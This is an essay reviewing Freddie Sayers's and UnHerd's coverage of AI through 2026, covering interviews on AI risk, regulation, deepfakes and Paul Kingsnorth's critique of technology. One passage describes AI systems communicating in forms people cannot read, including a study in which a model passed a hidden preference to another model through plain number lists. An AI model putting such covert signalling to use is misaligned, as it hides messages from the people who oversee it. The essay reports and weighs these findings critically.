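When Sayers began hosting AI episodes in 2025, he approached the subject through economics. On 27 January the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI app, sent American technology shares down sharply. DeepSeek's developers said they had trained a model at a fraction of the usual cost, and investors wondered whether the industry would still need so many of Nvidia's expensive chips. That day Sayers asked the economists John Rapley and Philip Pilkington whether a market crash was coming. The question was premature as a guide to the AI boom. Sayers held another emergency discussion about falling markets that April, but President Trump's tariffs had caused that fall, and in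 December 2026 UnHerd ran an article that cited a record rise in American shares as evidence of AI's importance.

Sayers interviewed Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher on Chinese industrial policy, in June 2025, after Chan wrote in The New York Times that China would be dominant and the United States irrelevant. Chan saw AI as one of several industries in which China was gaining ground, along with robotics and electric cars, and China already dominated steel, aluminium and battery manufacturing. They discussed whether Trump's tariffs and cuts to research funding were helping China, and whether an ageing population and a weakening economy might still hold it back. Chan's argument was about which country gets ahead, whereas Bostrom's alignment problem would be just as serious whoever won.

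In March 2026, Helen Thompson, a professor of political economy at Cambridge, linked AI to the war in Iran. She thought the American government might have a plan to use energy markets against China, and that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil, helped the United States in the AI race. China buys a lot of oil from the Gulf, so the closure would certainly have hurt it. The connection with AI is weaker, because data centres run on electricity, which China generates mostly from coal. It is also hard to tell whether any benefit to the United States was planned or a lucky side effect. Two days before Thompson's comments, Sayers and the political scientist Robert Pape had discussed whether Trump had lost control of the war.

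In the autumn of 2026 Sayers returned to the risk of catastrophe in an interview with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. The interview began with the suspicious death of a researcher in the Russian city of Irkutsk, then turned to the possibility that AI could speed up experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Bostrom had raised a related worry in 2023, when he said he hoped companies would test new models to check that they could not help anyone make biological weapons.

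### The written coverage

UnHerd covers AI more closely in its articles than on the show. On 7 and 8 November 2025, for example, it ran three pieces on the subject. One reported a warning from Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, that people would have fewer rights if America lost the AI race. Gavin Haynes wrote that no other country could keep up with the United States and China, and Oliver Bateman wrote that big technology companies were using automation as an excuse to abandon their diversity commitments.

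By September 2026 UnHerd's AI coverage was mainly about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". UnHerd published a long article on the subject on each of three successive Fridays, starting with Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), followed by the philosopher Kathleen Stock's *The cult of AI armageddon* (2026) and the political writer Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). UnHerd's hostility to AI also extended to art, and in October it published the satirist Andrew Doyle's *AI art is for prigs* (2026).

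Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He is glad that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who seldom agree, both seem to think so. Trump had written that the existing justice system could easily deal with bad uses of AI. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and had been a guest on UnHerd's show in 2025, had written that the authorities could already charge companies and their bosses for releasing dangerous products.

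Lind makes Khan sound more like an ally than she is. In the post he quotes, she also wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". She was warning against neglecting existing laws, which is compatible with wanting new ones.

Lind rejects two alternatives, industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new AI law. The legal scholar Aram Gavoor had defended self-regulation by pointing to industries that follow agreed norms without direct state enforcement. Lind replies that, with two exceptions, these are mostly industries that can do the public little harm. His main objection to both alternatives is that it is a mistake to regulate the technology as a whole. "There is no 'one' AI," he writes, only a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security.

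This makes sense for a faulty medical device or a fraudulent advertisement. It is less convincing for general-purpose models, since the same system can write a business letter and help attack a computer network. Prosecuting a company after an accident also assumes that people will survive it. If Bostrom is right that the builders of a superintelligence may get only one attempt, a law that mainly punishes past mistakes would come too late. Lind's title calls that fear a panic, so the disagreement is partly about how seriously to take it.

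Ough (2026) takes a very different line in *Analogue Andy doesn’t get AI*, complaining that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had only just noticed AI. Two days earlier, on 30 November 2026, Burnham had called on other countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as "We need to draw a line in the sand". Ough points out that earlier governments moved faster. Rishi Sunak held an international safety summit in 2023 and set up the AI Security Institute, which Ough calls the best in the world, and Keir Starmer commissioned a plan to spread the use of AI.

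Burnham, by contrast, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Ough credits with the government's best work on AI. He also admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI a Cabinet minister. According to Ough, Burnham took a serious interest in AI only after hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions and the Institute sent a stern letter.

The break-up of the department is Ough's best evidence, because it was a decision with practical consequences. He relies on unnamed sources for his claim that officials briefed Burnham many times and failed to interest him. He also notes that Burnham has never publicly mentioned trying a chatbot, but that is weak evidence about whether he can govern the technology. A prime minister who comes late to a subject can still have a good proposal. Ough expects Burnham to end up wanting to capture AI's benefits while limiting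 its risks, as most public figures do, and complains that this is too obvious to count as an insight.

Ough considers AI the most important technological development of the age and wants a government with expert institutions and a prime minister who pays attention to it. If Lind is right that there is no single AI to govern, Burnham's decision to break up the department looks less foolish, since hospitals, banks and the armed forces would each need their own rules.

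## Sayers's own interviews about AI and human life

Sayers's fullest published discussion of AI is an interview with Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer who lives on a smallholding in the west of Ireland. They spoke at the UnHerd Club in September 2025, on the day Kingsnorth's book *Against the Machine* came out. UnHerd released the video with an edited transcript, Sayers's *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025). AI takes up only part of the conversation, because Kingsnorth sees it as the latest product of something much older.

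### Kingsnorth and the Machine

Kingsnorth calls this older thing the Machine, the technological and economic order that he says uproots human life. His book opens with a poem by Robinson Jeffers about fish that don't notice the net closing around them. He told Sayers that London seems more machine-like every time he visits, with cameras everywhere and cafés where customers have to scan a code to read the menu. He also describes the Machine as a way of seeing. He thinks modern people are good at taking the world apart but have lost sight of the whole, and that they now believe in endless progress much as their ancestors believed in God.

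Sayers asked when it all went wrong and listed candidates from the book, including Thomas Aquinas, the Reformation and the invention of the car. Kingsnorth added the pyramids. Lewis Mumford, a critic of technology, had described ancient Egypt as a machine whose parts were slaves. Kingsnorth put most of the blame on the Enlightenment and the scientific and industrial revolutions. Still, a term that covers both the pharaohs' slaves and a digital menu is hard to argue with, because almost anything could be an example of it. *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, called his critique "frustratingly broad" but allowed that he might be right.

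Kingsnorth sums up what people have lost as "the four Ps": people, place, prayer and the past. He says most cultures have rested on some combination of these, and that the modern world replaces them with consumerism, ideology and finally technology. He admits that sorting human life into a list is itself rather machine-like.

Sayers asked whether any of this was new, since Ovid wrote about a lost golden age and William Morris imagined a return to a simpler England. Kingsnorth said he didn't mind the comparison with Ovid. He agreed that every period had the usual human problems, but insisted that the modern outlook cuts people off from things that most earlier societies took for granted. He may be right, even if the complaint is old. But he had told Sayers that his argument starts with a feeling of loss, and if people in every age have had that feeling, it can't show that this age is worse.

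### The Antichrist and the data centres

When Sayers asked whether he saw AI as something "devilish", Kingsnorth first talked about the people who build it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that machines will overtake human intelligence, was once asked whether God exists and replied, "Not yet." Kingsnorth thought such people sounded like prophets or priests, and he compared them to Adam and Eve eating the forbidden fruit to become like gods.

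Sayers wondered if the engineers' spiritual language was only the excitable rhetoric of Silicon Valley. Kingsnorth answered that he is a Christian and believes in external forces of evil, but that he had only an intuition and wasn't trying to prove anything. He said that since the engineers talk about AI in spiritual terms, everyone else should think about it that way too. Sayers pointed out that Kingsnorth's book goes further, naming the Antichrist and describing the machines as a body whose mind is still developing. Kingsnorth stood by that, but said he didn't know whether the mind was the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something people had made, and he doubted that humans could create a mind at all.

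The way engineers talk is evidence about the engineers but only weak evidence about the machines, and someone who calls a computer a god may simply be showing off. The ordinary case for worrying about superintelligence doesn't require an evil spirit either, since the alignment problem that Nick Bostrom described to Florence Read could end in disaster without malice on anyone's part.

Kingsnorth also admitted that he might be making a fuss about nothing. He said that over the next five years, either AI would prove to be a bubble and burst, or the world would enter "very uncharted territory". Both could happen. Internet shares crashed in 2000, ruining many investors, but the internet still went on to change most people's lives.

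Sayers pressed Kingsnorth hardest on sabotage. Kingsnorth had said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, wanted to bomb data centres. Sayers replied that the idea was in Kingsnorth's own book, and that Kingsnorth was "not explicitly calling for it" but was "not not calling for it" either. Kingsnorth said that bombing data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, but that somebody would build new ones unless people changed their way of seeing.

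Paul Kingsnorth is happy to be called a Luddite, after the English workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. In the 1990s, police arrested him for chaining himself to bridges during protests against a motorway through Twyford Down, a hill in Hampshire, according to Cherwell's *In Conversation with Paul Kingsnorth*. He told Sayers that he still more or less believes in non-violent direct action, and that destroying a technology that threatens life is justifiable if it harms nobody. But he couldn't see how to apply this to a global network with no central computer to attack. Asked whether people should bomb data centres or read Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who argues that the West relies too much on the brain's left hemisphere, Kingsnorth said, "Probably both, but I don't know." His own rule is never to use an AI.

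Sayers got a franker answer than the line he had quoted from the book, but then changed the subject. He could have asked how anyone would bomb a data centre without harming people, since engineers and guards work there and hospitals may depend on its computers.

Sayers then turned to the radical Right. The anti-immigration activist Tommy Robinson had just led a huge march in London, and Sayers thought a reader of the book might feel inspired to join one. He noted how often Kingsnorth used the word "indigenous". Kingsnorth replied that he was attacking a global capitalism that flattens every culture, and he dismissed Christian nationalism as "balls". He said anyone who starts talking about racial purity has been "suckered". He cited the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote during the Nazi occupation that modern people had lost their roots and that the Nazis had turned this real loss into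 something monstrous.

Kingsnorth also wants to let "the West" die as an idea because he thinks its defenders are mostly defending the Machine. Nationalists would therefore find him an awkward ally. He calls himself a "reactionary radical", a phrase that the sociologist Craig Calhoun (the transcript has "John") used for people like the Luddites, who resisted the factories that threatened their households but wanted a better life than the one they already had. This clarifies Kingsnorth's own position but doesn't fully answer Sayers, who had asked what readers might do with the book, and Weil's example shows how easily a political movement can exploit a longing for roots.

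### Claims that Sayers let pass

Kingsnorth misdescribed Yudkowsky's position to Sayers. He said Yudkowsky wants to bomb the data centres of any country where someone is developing AI and "destroy their electricity network", and called him "a kind of Silicon Valley Ted Kaczynski". In Time magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement to stop all large AI training runs, shut down the big computing clusters and track sales of the chips they use, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at the risk of war.

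This is an extreme proposal, and Kingsnorth was right about the bombing. But Yudkowsky wrote nothing about wrecking electricity networks, and he proposed airstrikes as a way for governments to enforce a ban. Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, acted alone and killed three people with homemade bombs. Kingsnorth also repeated a common objection to Yudkowsky, that if one group stopped building AI, another would carry on. Yudkowsky's answer is the international agreement, which Kingsnorth didn't mention, though one can doubt that the United States and China would ever sign it.

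He also overstated how hard AI would be to stop. A chatbot may run on computers in many places, but training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, usually in a few very large data centres, which is why Yudkowsky concentrated on those centres.

Kingsnorth's claim that AIs are "already talking to each other in ways people can't understand" has some basis. In 2017 Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other, and the bots drifted into garbled, repetitive English because nothing in the training rewarded them for using normal English. The researchers then changed the training to prevent this. In early 2025 programmers demonstrated two voice assistants that switched from speech to beeps once each had recognised the other as an AI. People couldn't understand the beeps by ear, but the programmers had chosen the code and software could translate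 it.

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, had provided better evidence two months before the interview. The researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the same model on those lists, it also came to favour owls, though the numbers contained no visible reference to them. But the researchers had arranged the transfer, and it generally failed when the two models didn't share the same starting point. None of these cases shows AIs holding secret conversations of their own accord.

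Kingsnorth also said that AIs were persuading teenagers to kill themselves. By then, American parents had sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides, but no court had yet decided the cases. His claim that nobody really knows how these systems work was better supported. Developers know how they train a model but often can't explain why it gives a particular answer.

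It would be unfair to expect an interviewer to check all this on stage, in a conversation that also covered the pyramids and Tommy Robinson. But UnHerd edited the transcript before publishing it and could have added a note about Yudkowsky.

Kingsnorth and Sayers had already discussed AI at the club on 22 May 2023, well before the podcast episodes of 2025. AI was one topic among several in that conversation, which UnHerd (2023) summarised that June. Kingsnorth told the same story about Kurzweil but spent more time on environmentalism, which he said the Left had taken over, and on the pandemic, to which he thought governments had responded in a typically machine-like way by locking people down and monitoring them. He also warned that people who try to change the world without changing themselves end up with Bolshevism. By 2025 AI had become central to his argument and he was prepared to consider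 bombing data centres, though he still thought a change of outlook mattered more.

### Reading, deepfakes and the Pope

Sayers's other interviews in this area are mostly about how technology affects people who already use it. In August 2025 he brought together James Marriott, a columnist for The Times, and Jared Henderson, a philosopher with a YouTube channel, for UnHerd's *Is this the Disenlightenment?* (2025). Marriott believes a "post-literate society" is emerging, in which people who no longer read books become shallow and easily distracted, with serious consequences for politics. Henderson has followed the decline of reading among young men at American colleges, but he is more interested in practical ways to revive the habit.

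UnHerd listed AI alongside smartphones and digital media as forces that might be reshaping people's minds. AI is the newest of the three, and people worried about the decline of reading long before ChatGPT. Phones already distract people from books, and AI could make things worse by summarising books so that people don't need to open them.

Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, had a more personal complaint. In Varoufakis (2026), *I’m watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, he recalled opening a link to a video of himself and failing to remember when he had recorded it. He found nothing wrong with the argument, but he was sitting at his desk in Athens in a blue shirt that had never left his house on a Greek island. The shirt revealed that the video was a deepfake, in which AI imitates a real person's face and voice. Hundreds more followed, including a batch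 in January 2026 in which the false Varoufakis commented on events in Venezuela.

Sayers interviewed Varoufakis about deepfakes on 30 December 2025, in UnHerd's *The deepfake era has begun* (2025). Varoufakis blames the owners of the big platforms, whom he compares to feudal lords living off rents. He argues that their algorithms favour whatever holds people's attention, so fakes spread quickly while the victims struggle to get them removed. He and Sayers also discussed what might happen once nobody can trust a recording. People might judge arguments purely on their merits, or good information might become a luxury for the elite while everyone else makes do with fabrications.

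The hopeful version works for some of what Varoufakis talks about, because a viewer can assess an argument about central banks without knowing who made it. But viewers can't work out by reasoning alone whether soldiers really entered a building in Caracas. They need a witness or a publication they trust. If reliable information becomes a luxury, subscription sites such as UnHerd will be among the sellers.

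In June 2026 Sayers took up the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the treatment of workers in the industrial age. Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed" and for major regulation to guard against dangers such as war and economic upheaval, as Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz reported in *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*.

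Leo and Kingsnorth are both Christians who fear what AI may do to human life, but they view technology very differently. According to the summary in Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*, Leo denies that technology is "inherently evil" or hostile to humanity. He also says it is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. On that view, better people and better laws could produce better AI. Kingsnorth suspects that something dark may be at work in the machines themselves, and regulation would be a poor defence against that.

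Sayers discussed the letter with Michael Knowles of The Daily Wire, an American conservative outlet, and UnHerd's Sohrab Ahmari. UnHerd's *Will Pope Leo divide the Right?* (2026) presented it as exposing divisions among American populists over technology regulation, international government and the Trump administration's relations with the Vatican. They might disagree because many populists want to restrain the big technology companies but also distrust international bodies, so a pope's call for stronger rules forces them to decide which matters more. One reader commented on UnHerd's site that only the most devout Catholics take encyclicals seriously as a guide. If so, the letter may have revealed the split without widening it much.

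McGilchrist, whose work Kingsnorth had recommended, spoke to Sayers twice in 2026. In April he argued that the left hemisphere treats the world as a collection of lifeless parts, and that myth and religious tradition can help people recover a sense of the whole. The second conversation was UnHerd's public event *Can AI rival the human soul?*, held at Conway Hall in London on 24 September. In advertising it, UnHerd suggested that a new form of "consciousness" had come to compete with the idea of being a person, and asked whether AI could overtake its creators. Consciousness and ability are separate matters, because a machine might outperform people at almost every task without feeling anything. The dangers Bostrom describes would be just as serious with such a machine.

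### Jonathan Haidt and the backlash against AI

Sayers's interview with Jonathan Haidt in July 2026 was about children and social media, and Haidt himself brought up AI. Haidt, an American social psychologist, wrote *The Anxious Generation*, which argues that smartphones and social media have harmed children. The British government was planning to ban under-16s from the main platforms, and Sayers put it to Haidt that many people on the Right saw the ban as a step towards censorship and the end of online anonymity.

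In the transcript UnHerd published, Haidt answered that governments should regulate the design of platforms and almost never what people say on them. They could, for example, forbid notifications to children at night or stop strangers from contacting twelve-year-olds. The age check would happen once, when someone opens an account, and a phone that already stored its owner's age could confirm whether the owner was old enough. Sayers pointed out that children share devices and can use a browser instead. Haidt conceded this but thought even a small obstacle would help, as age limits reduce drinking without ending it.

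When Sayers asked about the prospects for such laws in America, Haidt said the public had turned against technology companies and was especially hostile to AI. He thought the companies had deceived parents about social media and then educational software, so people were now sceptical of the next product. Later he said AI had been "deeply threatening to people, as I think it should be", and spoke of a coming "job apocalypse" and "many other threats".

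Sayers asked whether an American government would accept damage to the economy to restrict technology companies. He didn't ask what the other threats were or how Haidt knew that mass unemployment was coming. Haidt doubted that restrictions would do much damage, since a country gains nothing in the long run by making its children "stupider and stupider and sicker and sicker". His argument was about social media and schools, and he offered no rules for AI. His distinction between design and content would be difficult to apply to a chatbot, because its design determines much of what it says.

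### What Sayers has said himself

Sayers has published his own opinions on lockdowns, disinformation ratings and the Epstein scandal, but apparently no opinion piece about AI. UnHerd lists nearly fifty articles under his name between November 2020 and July 2026, and none has AI in its title, not even the Kingsnorth interview, which is listed as "how to fight the Machine".

A few of his remarks to guests come close to the subject. While asking Haidt why America had been slow to regulate the technology industry, he called technology "a huge growth engine in the American economy" and described social media and big tech as a "genius creation" that had conquered the world. Both remarks were about the industry in general. When he used the word "devilish" with Kingsnorth, he was describing Kingsnorth's opinion.

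Sayers did not say in either interview whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction or how governments should regulate it. He may have said more on stage with McGilchrist or on social media, but he has no known public position on either issue.
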